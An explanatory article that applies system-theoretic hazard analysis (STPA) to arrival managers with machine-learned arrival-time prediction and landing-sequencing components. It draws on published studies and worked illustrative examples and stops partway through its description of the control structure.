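# System-theoretic hazard analysis (STPA) of machine-learned arrival management and runway sequencing

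## How are arriving aircraft put in order, and what does STPA examine?

Arrival management means arranging aircraft bound for the same airport into a smooth and safe flow for landing. The aircraft come from several directions and, without intervention, would often reach the runway only seconds apart. Only one can land on a runway at a time, so controllers have to form a queue while the aircraft are still far away. At busy airports they use software called an arrival manager, which predicts when each aircraft will reach the runway, proposes a landing order and gives each aircraft a target time. In some newer versions, a model trained on past traffic makes part of the predictions.

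System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding, before any accident, how a system could reach a dangerous state. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, now explains it to safety specialists. Its *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) traces STPA to an accident model that MIT professor Nancy Leveson introduced in 2004.

Searches turned up no published STPA of an arrival manager with machine-learned components. Statements with a named source are based on published work. The hazard tables, unsafe control actions and worked figures for arrival managers are illustrations and are labelled as such where they appear.

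### From cruise to landing

An airliner cruising 300 nautical miles from a large airport is in radio contact with an en-route controller in an area control centre. The centre's airspace is divided into sectors, and each sector's controller hands the aircraft to the next as it crosses them. Controllers in the last en-route sectors start its descent and pass it to approach control, which merges the streams of aircraft from different directions and turns each aircraft onto the final approach. At hub airports, a separate controller, the "Director", handles the turn onto final approach and concentrates on keeping the aircraft on the final track closely but safely spaced (Itoh, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2019, *Macroscopic Analysis to Identify Stage Boundaries in Multi-Stage Arrival Management*). The tower controller then clears the aircraft to land.

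Two further parties affect the flight, usually without speaking to the pilots. The sequence manager, often a controller in the approach unit, supervises the arrival manager software. This person sets the landing rate, enters runway closures, finds a new place for an aircraft that breaks off its landing, and swaps aircraft in the queue when needed. They also reserve gaps for "pop-up" flights, which take off from airports inside the software's range.

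Flow management mostly acts earlier, keeping demand on airports and sectors within their capacity, for instance by holding departures on the ground. In the United States, traffic management units in the en-route centres and a national command centre oversee it, according to *Traffic Flow Management*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

How much controllers adjust the queue depends on the distance from the runway. Itoh and colleagues used two years of radar tracks and flight plans for Tokyo International Airport to measure flight times in rings 10 nautical miles wide. For traffic from the south-west, the variation in flight time grew sharply between 30 and 50 miles out, just before the terminal area, because controllers were spacing aircraft there. Controllers metered the flow between 50 and 200 miles out, and beyond 200 miles they gave priority to the airlines'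 own procedures. The data come from one airport in 2016 and 2017, but they show that the queue can still be changing when aircraft are 30 to 50 miles out.

### What the arrival manager works out

*Arrival Manager Implementation Guidelines and Lessons Learned* (Hasevoets and Conroy, 2010), written for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, describes how European centres put arriving aircraft in order. The software picks up a flight about 150 to 200 nautical miles from touchdown. A trajectory predictor then calculates the flight's estimated time of arrival (ETA) from its flight plan, its radar position, the wind, a model of how that type of aircraft performs, and known restrictions such as a limit of 250 knots below about 10,000 feet. The ETA is when the aircraft would reach the runway, or a named point before it, if there were no other traffic.

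The range has been growing, and Itoh and colleagues report that the European research programme SESAR has worked on extending it from about 80 miles to more than 350. A predicted trajectory becomes less reliable the further the aircraft is from the airport, and with a range of 500 miles some aircraft in the queue have not yet taken off.

The software then puts the aircraft in order, usually first come, first served by ETA, though an airport may prefer to share delay more evenly or to group aircraft by wake category. A heavy aircraft leaves turbulent air behind it, so a lighter one following needs a larger gap. The older scheme had three weight categories and three distances, few enough for controllers to remember. RECAT-EU, a newer European scheme, has six categories and eight distances, and Itoh and colleagues argue that controllers need a tool to apply them.

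The arrival manager adds these gaps down the queue, along with any wider spacing that the sequence manager has entered, and so arrives at a target time for each aircraft. The delay that remains is a subtraction:

time to lose = target time − ETA

EUROCONTROL calls a negative result a "time to gain". *Human-Centred Design in Air Traffic Control Systems* (Rossi, 2024), a master's thesis written at the Italian air navigation provider ENAV, uses the same subtraction but calls a positive result a "gain".

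In Rossi's account, the software then divides the delay among the sectors that the flight will cross. It starts with the outermost sector, assigns it as much delay as it can absorb, and passes the rest inward. In his example, three sectors can absorb three, five and ten minutes, so the software divides a ten-minute delay into three, five and two. It would advise holding, in which an aircraft flies racetrack circuits, only if the delay exceeded the combined 18 minutes.

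Losing time in cruise burns less fuel than circling at low level, but aircraft can slow down only slightly in cruise. Itoh and colleagues cite the Airbus A330, which cruises between Mach 0.79 and Mach 0.86 and would need at least 420 nautical miles to lose the four minutes of one standard holding pattern. This is why approach control still gets a share of the delay. Each unit's controllers choose whether to absorb their share with a lower speed, a longer path or a hold. Some arrival managers also suggest a speed or a turn.

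The software keeps revising the whole plan until a set point before landing, called the freeze horizon, after which it no longer changes the order by itself. According to Rossi, constant reshuffling close to the runway would confuse the approach controller and add to the workload at a delicate stage. Some centres freeze the order early for stability, while others let the software keep adjusting it until late in the flight.

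The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a US counterpart called Time-Based Flow Management. The paper *Traffic Management Advisor (TMA)* describes how the scheduling software recomputes target times with every radar update until the freeze horizon. Inside the horizon, each flight's delay goes directly to the en-route controllers.

Frozen times can still change. FAA's *Section 25. Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM)* provides for a "reschedule", in which staff have the software recalculate times it had already frozen. Changing the settings can also trigger one. Staff at the facility in charge must coordinate with the affected sectors and supporting facilities before they update the schedule, which suggests that the FAA expects a reschedule to be disruptive.

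### Three aircraft, 90 seconds apart

The following case is an illustration with invented figures. Aircraft A, B and C are heading for one runway, and the required gap is 90 seconds for every pair, which allows 40 landings an hour. Each aircraft gets the later of two times: its own ETA, or the target time of the aircraft ahead plus 90 seconds. In symbols, with E for the ETA and T for the target time,

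T₁ = E₁, and Tᵢ = max(Eᵢ, Tᵢ₋₁ + 90 s).

Suppose also that the en-route sectors can absorb at most 60 seconds per aircraft.

| Aircraft | ETA | Target time | Time to lose | En-route share | Approach share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| B | 10:00:30 | 10:01:30 | 60 s | 60 s | 0 s |
| C | 10:01:20 | 10:03:00 | 100 s | 60 s | 40 s |

If A were a heavy aircraft and B had to follow 120 seconds behind, B and C would each be delayed another 30 seconds. The FAA explains its own system with a similar example, in which three flights are due at the edge of New York's terminal airspace at 11:00 and the software reschedules them to 11:00, 11:05 and 11:10.

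In the order A, C, B, aircraft C gets the target time 10:01:30 and loses 10 seconds, and B gets 10:03:00 and loses 150. The total delay is 160 seconds, the same as before. But B would otherwise land 50 seconds ahead of C and now has to land 90 seconds behind, so C has to pass it on the way. If the two are on separate routes or at different levels at that moment, they do not conflict. If they are on the same route and at the same level, they are on course to collide unless a controller steps in.

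### Who keeps the aircraft apart

Controllers do step in, because they are responsible for separation at every stage. Hasevoets and Conroy state that the sector controller remains responsible for the safety of the flight and for how the aircraft absorbs its delay. They add that the software's advisories are not necessarily free of conflicts, and they give a similar example in which the order places a faster aircraft ahead of one that is physically in front of it, and the controller has to make sure it can overtake safely.

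A poor landing order is therefore a request for an awkward manoeuvre, not yet a danger. The controller can carry out the manoeuvre while keeping the two aircraft at different heights, or decline it and ask the sequence manager to swap them back.

The order may still affect safety. In US centres, *11-1-3. Time Based Flow Management (TBFM)* requires controllers to meet the software's times to within one minute during metering. The rule allows other spacing methods when the displayed delay fluctuates, and exceptions for certain sectors. Even so, a controller with a full sector and a one-minute tolerance has less freedom to reject an awkward order than the word "advisory" suggests. Every extra manoeuvre also takes the controller's attention away from the other aircraft in the sector.

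### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the method in the *STPA Handbook*. An analyst first identifies losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, such as deaths or the destruction of an aircraft. The analyst then uses these to identify hazards, which are system states that, together with some worst-case set of outside conditions, will lead to a loss. The handbook's first aviation example of a hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation. This is a hazard even if the aircraft miss each other, whereas a collision would be a loss. "The software picks the wrong order" is a possible cause, rather than a loss or a hazard. The analyst leaves causes for later to avoid narrowing the search too early.

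The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. In an illustrative version for arrivals, the sequence manager sits at the top, setting the landing rate and correcting the order. The arrival manager sends target times to the en-route and approach controllers. They instruct the flight crews, who fly the aircraft. Radar positions and the pilots' replies travel back up. Because an arrow means only that a channel exists and the recipient need not obey, the diagram can include a tool that only advises as a controller.

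Every controller in the diagram, human or automatic, has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. For people, this is a mental model. The arrival manager's process model contains the ETAs, the current order and the runway in use. An en-route controller's process model contains the traffic in the sector, the instructions already given, and the target times as they stood when the controller last looked. These models can differ even when neither is faulty.

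In the third step the analyst takes each command and looks for the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call the result an unsafe control action. They allow four kinds, which they describe as provably complete, and they show them on an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- The controller does not give the command: no braking after landing.
- It gives the command in the wrong situation: braking during a normal take-off.
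- It gives the command too early, too late or out of order: braking that starts too long after touchdown.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long: braking that ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

The context matters most, because designers would never have included a command that was always unsafe. It must describe the actual situation. A controller's mistaken belief about that situation is a cause, which the analysis addresses later. One example from the three aircraft is "the en-route controller slows B while C is closing on it from behind, on the same route and at the same level." The same instruction would be routine if C were 2,000 feet higher.

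Finally, the analyst works backwards from the unsafe control action to identify loss scenarios, which explain how it could happen. The controller may have failed outright (if it is a machine), used poor decision rules, received an unsafe instruction from another controller, or had a wrong process model because feedback was late, missing or misread. The analyst also has to consider safe commands that are not carried out as intended, such as a correct speed instruction that the crew never hears.

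### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Older methods of hazard analysis examine a system's components separately. They assume that accidents begin when a component fails, estimate how often each one fails, and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas point out that this works only if the components behave the same alone as together and no feedback loops connect them. Arrival management has such a feedback loop. A predicted arrival time leads a controller to slow an aircraft, which changes the radar data the software uses for its next prediction.

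One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after touchdown, are dangerous in the air, so they were designed not to deploy until switches registered weight on the wheels. The touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches did not trip. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment. Leveson and Thomas attribute the accident to the design of the whole system, since they find no individual component whose failure explains it. ICAO likewise says that parts that are safe in isolation can interact in ways that erode safety.

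The three aircraft can illustrate this too. The sequence manager moves C ahead of B for a good reason, and the software recalculates the target times correctly. A controller in one sector slows B by the amount shown, and a controller in the neighbouring sector keeps C's speed up, also as shown. B and C then reach the merge point at the same time and level, and the next controller, who has just accepted both, has very little time to separate them. The arrival manager met its specification, which did not include detecting conflicts, and both controllers met their target times. An engineer who checked each part separately would find nothing to repair, because nobody had assigned any person or program to check the merge point when the order changed.

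## Which parts of an arrival manager are learned, and how do they err?

In the three-aircraft example, people had written every rule the software followed, so an engineer could at least read them. A learned component has no such rules to read. Its developers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a computer tunes those numbers until the outputs match a collection of past cases as closely as possible. To check the result, an engineer has to measure how often it is wrong, by how much, and in what traffic.

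Plenty of arrival automation involves no learning. Hajizadeh, Polishchuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Dantzig-Wolfe Reformulation for Automated Aircraft Arrival Routing and Scheduling*, compute arrival routes and landing times for Stockholm Arlanda by mathematical programming, which searches for the best plan that satisfies a list of stated constraints. Their model solved half an hour of heavy traffic in 5 seconds to 13 minutes, where an earlier version had needed up to 41 hours. Researchers have applied learning to two parts of the work. They use it to predict when aircraft will arrive, because physics alone does not predict what controllers will do, and to choose the landing order, because exact calculation can be too slow for live traffic.

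### Predicting the arrival time

The most modest design replaces only the trajectory predictor with a learned model. Kim, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction*, argue that physics-based predictors cannot properly account for controllers' interventions. A learned predictor is instead trained on records of past flights to predict, from data describing an aircraft at one moment, how many seconds passed before it landed. In use, it outputs an ETA for each aircraft, and a conventional optimiser turns the ETAs into a landing order and target times.

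In *Efficient Real-Time Aircraft ETA Prediction via Feature Tokenization Transformer*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a predictor for Singapore Changi Airport from the tracks of 8,300 aircraft in October 2022. Its inputs are position, ground speed, bearing from the airport, landing direction, day and hour, wake category and the airport weather report. They trained the model on 23 days of data, tuned it on four and tested it on another four. For aircraft between 10 and 300 nautical miles out, its predicted landing times were off by 105 seconds on average. The average error was 112 seconds for XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

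Kim and colleagues' model takes the last two minutes of track for every aircraft within 70 nautical miles of Incheon, in South Korea, and predicts all their landing times together. On traffic from 2023, its predictions were off by 38 seconds on average, compared with 56 for XGBoost. Its errors were smaller than those of the Changi model, but the aircraft were much closer to landing, so the difference doesn't show that it is a better model.

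In one case from Incheon, flight ACA063 had plenty of space behind the aircraft ahead, and the controller gave it a shortcut, so it landed before KAL856. Models that treated each aircraft separately predicted the opposite order because KAL856 had less distance left to fly. Kim and colleagues' model predicted the right order because it had learned from the records that controllers tend to give shortcuts in this situation. It also outputs a standard deviation for each predicted landing time. When one aircraft left its route in cloudy weather, the standard deviations became large for the aircraft farther out.

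*A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses an XGBoost model to predict when an aircraft will cross the 50-nautical-mile boundary, rather than when it will land, because holding and turns make the last part of the flight hard to predict. At Changi, flight times over the last 50 nautical miles had a spread of 204 seconds, against 81 for the much longer stretch from 200 miles to 50. From the boundary, an optimiser plans routes, speeds and holds, and revises them as the traffic moves. The boundary predictions were still off by 170 seconds on average. That figure comes from a single day, so it does not show whether crossing times are easier to predict than landing times.

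The optimiser in this design has an explicit rule that no aircraft may overtake another on the same route segment, so it would never plan the swap of B and C from the three-aircraft example if both were on one segment. The optimiser's input times may be wrong, but an engineer can still read the rule and test whether the plan obeys it.

### Copying the controllers' order

Other researchers train a model on the landing orders that controllers chose. *A Data-Driven Method for Arrival Sequencing and Scheduling Problem* (Du, Zhang and Kang, 2023) describes one such method, published by Jung, Hong and Lee in 2018. For every pair of aircraft, the model estimates the probability that controllers would land one ahead of the other. The method adds up each aircraft's probabilities to get a score, then sorts the aircraft by score to get the landing order.

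In an invented example, the model puts A ahead of B with probability 0.9, A ahead of C with 0.8, and B ahead of C with 0.6. The scores are 1.7 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C, so the output is A, B, C. On the controller's screen, B's place ahead of C looks as settled as A's place ahead of B, although the model estimates that controllers would have put C ahead of B in four cases out of ten.

Models are trained to copy controllers because controllers often do not use the mathematically best order. Tang and Abbass (2018), in *Behavioral Learning of Aircraft Landing Sequencing*, write that even where optimisation tools exist, the order controllers adopt differs significantly from the one the tools propose. Du and colleagues add that controllers spend extra effort following an order far from the one they would have chosen.

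Du and colleagues estimate the controllers' landing order by predicting each aircraft's flight time through the terminal area, partly from the number of other arrivals there. The predictions come from random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, trained on 7,141 tracks recorded at Changsha, China, in December 2019. The aircraft are then sorted by predicted landing time, and an optimiser spaces them without changing the order.

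In the Incheon study, Kim and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how closely such a sorted order matched the actual one. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs. Their model scored 0.982, and XGBoost scored 0.978. A τ of 0.982 means that about 0.9% of pairs were reversed. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, so at that rate one pair would be reversed in every two or three groups of ten. In most of the 45 pairs, the aircraft are far apart and easy to order, so the mistakes are likely to fall on close neighbours, where the order matters most to controllers.

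A program that imitates controllers learns what they did but not why. Tang and Abbass trained theirs on landing orders produced by a simple simulated rule, and withheld both the rule's aim and the minimum gaps between aircraft. They conclude that a program can learn the behaviour from very limited information. This is encouraging for accuracy but less so for safety. A program with no minimum gaps to apply can only repeat orders that happened to respect them, so another part of the software has to check the gaps.

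*Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (2019) uses inverse reinforcement learning, which treats recorded flights as good solutions to an unknown problem and estimates the objective function that would make them so. From US traffic data, the method learned to imitate arrival routes and separation rules. An engineer can inspect an estimated objective function more easily than a list of preferred arrival orders, though several different functions may explain the same flights.

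### Trial and error in a simulation

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program makes decisions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward for the results. Over many attempts, it shifts towards decisions that produce a higher total reward. The reward is the training target because the program has no correct landing order to copy.

*A Graph-Enhanced Deep-Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Aircraft Landing Problem* (Maru, 2025) uses deep reinforcement learning to schedule landings. The program takes each aircraft's earliest, latest and preferred landing times, its wake category, and the penalty for landing it early or late, and produces a schedule. An "actor" chooses what to do next, and a "critic" estimates how good the choice was. On benchmark data that include peak traffic at Paris-Orly, Maru reports that the program produced a schedule in under a second, with 99.95% less computing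 time than exact optimisation and 38% higher runway throughput than first come, first served.

These figures measure schedule efficiency, not prediction accuracy. Maru's formulation takes the earliest and latest landing times as given, so the figures do not reflect ETA errors. A throughput gain as large as 38% must depend heavily on the mix of aircraft and the use of runways in the test data, because reordering landings on one full runway would gain nothing if every pair of aircraft needed the same 90-second gap.

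A program trained in this way can earn a high reward and still propose a poor order if the reward leaves something out. Maru's constraints apply to landing times. They include a list of pairs whose order must not change, but when B and C are one behind the other on the same route, someone has to add them to that list. Otherwise the program can swap them without losing reward, and the controllers have to arrange the overtaking.

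Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to related tasks. *Real-time Departure Slotting in Mixed-Mode Operations using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pham, Chan and colleagues) fits departures between arrivals at Zurich, and *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for System-Level Flight Delay Absorption* (Malhotra, Lim and Alam, 2022) studies how flights can absorb delay. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) lists the certification of such programs for safety-critical work among the remaining gaps.

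### What was in service, and a prototype for Alicante

*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, July 2026) states that AI-based systems were not in operational use in air traffic control rooms when it was published, though it allows for some AI tools in less critical roles, such as weather prediction. The statement comes from researchers, not the providers that run control centres, and it is not an inventory of systems in use. A supplier could put a fitted arrival-time model inside a conventional arrival manager without describing it as AI. On this evidence, though, all three designs are still at the research stage.

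The same paper describes a working prototype, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which the European research project HAIKU built for the tower at Alicante, in Spain. The assistant proposes a combined order for landings and take-offs on the airport's single runway. It is a tool for tower controllers and is not shared with en-route or approach controllers, so it can illustrate how a learned component errs but not how several units work from one plan.

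The assistant's learned part is an XGBoost model that uses an aircraft's characteristics, position and speed to predict how many seconds remain until it lands. The model has two versions, one for landings towards the west and one for the east, and the assistant selects the one that matches the runway in use. The developers trained both on about 1,000 hours of simulator traffic, with roughly 10,000 landings and as many take-offs.

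A conventional mathematical-programming solver combines the predicted landing times with taxi times, departure gates, take-off slots and wake categories, and returns an order with a runway time for each aircraft. Another module adds a short explanation. In one example, a departure is due to use the runway between two landings, but the assistant moves the second arrival ahead of it and explains that this arrival is "approaching too fast". Tower controllers have tried the assistant in a simulator, and they remain free to reject its proposals.

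Here the solver can be correct and still give bad advice. If the learned model predicts that an arrival will land a minute later than it really will, the solver finds room for a take-off where there is none, and nothing in its calculation would reveal the mistake.

### Traffic unlike the training data

A learned model is reliable only for traffic that resembles its training data. Engineers call a mismatch between the two "distribution shift". According to Stroeve and colleagues, two likely sources for the Alicante assistant are wind conditions missing from the training set and aircraft with unusual speed profiles, such as military ones.

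Wind can easily shift an arrival time by as much as the gap between two aircraft. An aircraft with 40 nautical miles to fly at a ground speed of 200 knots needs 12 minutes. Another 20 knots of headwind adds 80 seconds, nearly the whole gap in the three-aircraft example. Models built from decision trees predict badly when the wind is stronger than any in their training data. Each branch of a tree ends in a fixed number, so the model gives the same answer for an extreme headwind as for the strongest one it was trained on.

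Some of these models also lack information they need. An aircraft's ground speed reflects the wind at its current altitude but not the wind it will meet as it descends. Huang and colleagues add the airport weather report, which describes the wind at the runway. Kim and colleagues use no weather data, which they name as a limitation.

How researchers split their data determines whether a test can detect such problems. Huang and colleagues picked their four test days at random from the same October as the training days, so the test is weak evidence of how the model would perform in another season. Kim and colleagues trained on the first 80% of the year and tested on the last 10%. This is closer to real use, where the traffic always comes after the training data.

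Unusual flights cause a similar difficulty. Huang and colleagues had no light aircraft in their data and coded the wake categories medium, heavy and super as 1, 2 and 3, so a light aircraft would need a number the model had never processed. They also removed outliers before training, a common step that makes a model more accurate on ordinary flights. If those outliers included emergencies or aborted landings, the model was not trained on the flights that most disturb a landing order.

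The Alicante assistant is also affected by the gap between simulation and reality. Simulated aircraft fly as the simulator's designers expected, whereas real crews brake earlier or later, query instructions and react to turbulence. The trials with controllers also took place in a simulator, so they could not measure how much accuracy the model would lose in real traffic. Stroeve and colleagues therefore list its robustness in real operations as uncertain.

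Regular updating may help a model handle new procedures. *Multi-Agent Based Transfer Learning for Data-Driven Air Traffic Applications* (2024) describes a model that trains on a large dataset from a major airport and then adapts to other airports. Using 2019 data from three South Korean airports, the paper reports high performance from regular updates with little data, including for procedures so new that no records exist. However, an update can only follow a change, so the model is weakest in the first days of a new procedure.

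Average error also doesn't measure how much a prediction changes from one update to the next. Huang and colleagues predicted ETAs once a second and found that XGBoost's values jumped up and down. In their example, two aircraft have ETAs of 10:05 and 10:08, and a second later 10:06 and 10:04, so their order flips. Their model gave smoother values in the flights they show. Two models with the same average error could therefore cause very different amounts of reshuffling before the freeze horizon.

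### Landing times that already contain controllers' decisions

An arrival manager needs an ETA that excludes the effects of other traffic, but recorded landing times include the effects of controllers slowing aircraft, turning them, holding them or giving them shortcuts. A model trained on these times learns to predict those effects too. At Changsha, the number of other arrivals in the terminal area was among the strongest influences on the predicted flight time, which suggests that the model had learned how long aircraft usually wait in a queue.

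This makes a prediction more accurate but can make the advice wrong. In the three-aircraft example, B had to lose 60 seconds to meet its target time of 10:01:30. Suppose a learned model gives B an ETA of 10:01:30 because aircraft in its position usually land a minute late, after controllers slow them down. The ETA then matches the target time, so the calculated time to lose is zero. If the controllers took this literally and did nothing, B would arrive only 30 seconds behind A.

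Developers could avoid the mistake by training only on flights that nobody delayed, but at a busy airport these are scarce and mostly come from quiet hours. They could also estimate the controllers' delay and subtract it, but that requires another model with its own errors. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by stopping the prediction at the 50-mile boundary, before most of the holding and turning happens.

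When a controller overrides the advised landing order, the records show only an ordinary radar track. Developers cannot tell the override from a landing that followed the plan unless they store the advice with the track. Learning from an override is useful if the controller was correcting a recurring mistake, but if the reason was a sick passenger or a closed taxiway, the model learns an unusual order without the circumstance that justified it.

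None of the studies described here retrained a model on traffic that its own advice had shaped, so the likely effects must be inferred. Suppose the ETA for one route is always 20 seconds too late. An aircraft in the queue still gets a target time 90 seconds behind the aircraft ahead. If its controllers steer to the target time, it lands on target, and the record does not show the error. If they instead delay it by the displayed amount, which is now 20 seconds too short, it arrives 20 seconds early, and the next controller has to restore the gap. Whether retraining can correct the error therefore depends on how controllers use the display.

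Retraining can also make a tool's poor decisions permanent. If the tool leaves 100 seconds between aircraft where 90 would do, and controllers comply, a model trained on the new records will learn to predict 100-second gaps. Its measured error may fall because aircraft now land when the tool planned. That would not show that the model predicts undisturbed flights any better. Frequent retraining, which helps against distribution shift, would strengthen this feedback.

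### The chance of a reversed order

How much an error matters depends on how close together two aircraft are. Suppose the model predicts that one aircraft will arrive d seconds before another. Suppose also that both errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and that ρ is the correlation between them. The actual gap then has mean d and variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the order is reversed whenever the actual gap is negative. The probability is

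P(reversed) = Φ(−d / (σ√(2(1 − ρ)))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For d = 60 seconds and σ = 30 seconds, this gives about 8% if the errors are independent and about 2% if ρ = 0.5.

The published errors are larger than 30 seconds. At Incheon the root-mean-square error, which equals σ if the errors have mean zero, was 58.5 seconds. At Changi the average error was 105 seconds, which would give a σ of about 131 seconds if the errors were normally distributed. The following illustration applies the formula to these values, again for two aircraft with predicted times a minute apart.

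| Standard deviation σ | Reversed if errors are independent | Reversed if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 8% | 2% |
| 58.5 s | 23% | 15% |
| 131 s | 37% | 32% |

The value for Changi mixes aircraft from 10 to 300 miles out, so it overstates the risk close to the airport and understates it far away. But it suggests that when aircraft are several hundred miles from landing and their ETAs are a minute apart, ordering them by ETA is only somewhat better than guessing. Even if the chance of reversal were 8% per pair, a queue of 16 aircraft a minute apart would contain on average slightly more than one reversed pair of neighbours.

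The correlation depends on where the aircraft come from. Two aircraft on the same route fly through the same wind, so their errors tend to be similar and leave the order unchanged. If they approach from opposite directions, a wind that delays one may speed up the other. With ρ = −0.5, the chance of reversal rises from 8% to 12%. Kim and colleagues' model gives each aircraft its own distribution and treats the aircraft as independent once it has accounted for the traffic. Combining two of these distributions would probably overestimate the chance of reversal within a stream and might underestimate it between opposing streams.

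A single normal curve also cannot represent two likely outcomes. Huang and colleagues found two peaks in the flight times of aircraft that arrived from the west and landed in one of the two runway directions. Suppose half of these aircraft take 20 minutes and half take 24. A model that minimises squared error predicts 22 minutes, which almost none of them take. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real landing times may have several peaks or a lopsided shape, which their normal distributions cannot capture.

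Rare large errors are the most serious departure from the formula. In a normal distribution centred on zero, the root-mean-square error is about 1.25 times the average absolute error, but at Incheon it was 1.54 times. Part of the difference arises because the Incheon figures combine aircraft near the airport with others farther out, and part may come from a few very bad predictions. At Changi, Huang and colleagues found that 1.8% of predictions for aircraft from the west between 50 and 100 nautical miles out missed by more than 40% of the remaining flight time, or more than six minutes for an aircraft with 15 minutes left to fly. If two aircraft are predicted to arrive three minutes apart, with independent errors and σ = 30 seconds, the formula gives about a one in 90,000 chance that their order reverses, but a single six-minute error in the wrong direction would be enough to reverse it.

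## When is a sequencing advisory unsafe?

A six-minute prediction error may waste some fuel, or it may bring two aircraft to the same place at the same time, so the size of the error does not determine whether an advisory is unsafe. The analysis below applies STPA to a generic arrival manager with a learned ETA model. Its hazards, tables and worked figures are illustrations, not published findings.

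### Losses and hazards

The analysis counts two kinds of loss: death or injury, and damage to an aircraft. Leveson and Thomas would also allow a failed mission or unhappy customers, and they ask analysts to record any losses left out. This analysis leaves out ordinary delay, cost and emissions. Airlines care about all three, but counting them as losses would make almost every imperfect landing order "unsafe".

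Four hazards could lead to these losses:

- Separation: two aircraft are closer than the minimum distance, or one follows another inside its wake minimum.
- Runway: an aircraft is landing or taking off and the runway is not clear.
- Fuel: an aircraft's delay exceeds what its fuel allows.
- Overload: a sector contains more traffic than its controller can separate.

A hazard must be something people inside the system can prevent. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can control whether radioactive material escapes but not the wind. The fuel hazard qualifies because controllers decide how long an aircraft waits, even though they do not decide how much fuel it carries or whether fog closes the airport it would divert to.

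Controller overload is the one entry on the list that may not be a hazard. Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the whole system rather than one component, and they list "operator is distracted" among the causes that people mistake for hazards. Overload seems similar, because it harms nobody by itself. An overloaded controller may then miss a conflict, but that is already covered by the separation hazard. The wording is also nearly circular, since the surest way to find out how much traffic a controller can separate is to observe when the controller fails to separate it.

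Sector overload is a state of the traffic and doesn't depend on which controller is on duty. People further upstream can also act on it. A flow manager cannot keep two particular aircraft apart over the merge point, but can hold three departures on the ground. In Leveson and Thomas's method, an analyst finds sub-hazards by asking what must be controlled to prevent a main hazard. Strictly, then, overload is a sub-hazard of lost separation. It is listed separately here because an analyst can see that a plan will overload a sector long before anyone could identify the two aircraft that will come too close. A working analysis would replace "more than its controller can separate" with a number, such as the sector's declared limit.

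### Who controls whom

The next step is the control structure. The following version is generic, and real centres divide the work differently.

| Controller | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Flow management | Delays departures, limits the number of flights per hour | Planned flights, expected landing rate, traffic counts for each sector |
| Sequence manager | Sets landing rate, spacing and runway; changes the order by hand | The arrival manager's display; calls from tower, approach and en-route staff |
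| Arrival manager | Publishes the order, target times and time to lose | Radar positions, flight plans, settings entered by the sequence manager |
| En-route controllers | Instruct crews on speed, level, route and holding | Radar, pilots' replies |
| Approach controllers | Instruct crews on speed, height and heading up to final approach | Radar, pilots' replies |
| Tower controller | Clears aircraft to land or take off; tells a crew to break off a landing | View of the runway, radar, pilots' replies |
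| Flight crew | Fly the aircraft | Instruments, view from the cockpit |

The arrival manager's display also informs the en-route and approach controllers. Neither group commands the other. They coordinate through aircraft handovers and telephone calls, which a control structure shows as a sideways arrow, and they can end up working to different arrival sequences.

Leveson and Thomas check whether the feedback is sufficient by starting from each controller's duties. For each duty, the analyst asks what information the controller needs and how it would get it. For the arrival manager, this soon reveals gaps in the feedback. To give an aircraft a time it can meet, the software needs the route ahead and the range of speeds the aircraft can fly. The flight plan and aircraft type supply most of this. To find a new place for an aircraft that has broken off its landing, the software must first detect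 that it has done so, either from the climb on radar or from an entry by the sequence manager.

Fuel is a larger gap, because radar does not measure how much an aircraft has left. The crew can report it to a controller by radio, and the controller can pass it on to the sequence manager, but if either message is missed, the software will treat an aircraft with ten minutes to spare like one with an hour.

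The software also needs a record of whether anyone is acting on its advice. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Update of 5.6.4 OSED* (2015), an operating concept for long-range arrival management, describes a live trial in autumn 2014 in which controllers at Reims, in France, slowed aircraft bound for London Heathrow. When a speed reduction had taken effect, the controller entered it in the tool. Without that entry, the software has only radar data, in which an aircraft slowed by its controller looks like one flying into a headwind. According to Leveson and Thomas, a common flaw in automatic controllers is that the program treats its last command as having worked.

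### An adviser drawn as a controller

The table treats the arrival manager as a controller, which is debatable. In the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Extended Arrival Management (AMAN) horizon* (2014), upstream air traffic controllers receive advisories and carry them out through their own instructions. The Reims trial explicitly put separation before metering, and controllers followed the advisories only when their workload allowed. On this evidence, the tool has no authority over anyone, and an analyst could draw it as a source of information, like a weather display.

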